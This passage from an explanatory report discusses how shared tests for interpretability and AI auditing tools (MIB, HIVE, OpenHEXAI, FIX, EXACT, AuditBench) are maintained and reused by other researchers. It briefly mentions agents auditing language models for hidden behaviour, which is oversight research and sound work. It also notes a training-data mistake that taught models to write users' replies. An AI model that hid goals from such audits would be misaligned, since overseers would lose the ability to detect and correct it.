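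Sheshadri and colleagues didn't have people investigate the same models, so we don't know whether the agent's results apply to human auditors. A person might have followed up on the programming clue. But AI companies may also use agents for real audits, and no human comparison is needed when the agent is the tool's actual user. The scores would still apply only to similar agents, since a more capable one might make better use of text completion without help.

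Shared tests need maintenance. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a mistake in their training data had taught some of the models to write the user's replies as well as their own. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments, so anyone comparing a new tool with the published scores has to use the corrected models.

### Which tests other researchers use

MIB has the clearest evidence of use by others, although several of its authors helped organise the shared task and another led one of the competing teams. At least two of the other entries came from teams whose lead authors hadn't worked on MIB. Entering is easy because a team only has to upload a file for the organisers to score.

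HIVE requires a new group of people for every method. This is inexpensive (Kim and colleagues spent $70 on one group of 50), but someone has to design the screens and recruit the participants. Kim and colleagues cite one study that reused HIVE, but it was led by Vikram Ramaswamy, who also co-wrote HIVE. The teams that created OpenHEXAI, FIX and the attention marks also produced the published comparisons that use them. EXACT was still a prototype in 2024, and its first scores came from earlier studies, several by the researchers who built EXACT.

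The auditing tests have spread mainly among connected researchers. Samuel Marks, who led the original game, is also an author of AuditBench, and Anthropic researchers worked on both and on the version with agents. AuditBench's models and code are public, so other groups can now add their own tools or replace the investigator.

OpenHEXAI could be used to check simulated users against people with little extra work, though none of these projects was designed for that. Every display in its comparison used the same 200 cases per dataset, and human results already exist for all of them. A researcher could give a simulated user the same cases and see whether it also does best with SHAP on the loan files and gains little from any explanation on the defendants. HIVE would be a harder test, because the simulated user would also have to be fooled by explanations of wrong outputs about as often as people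 were.
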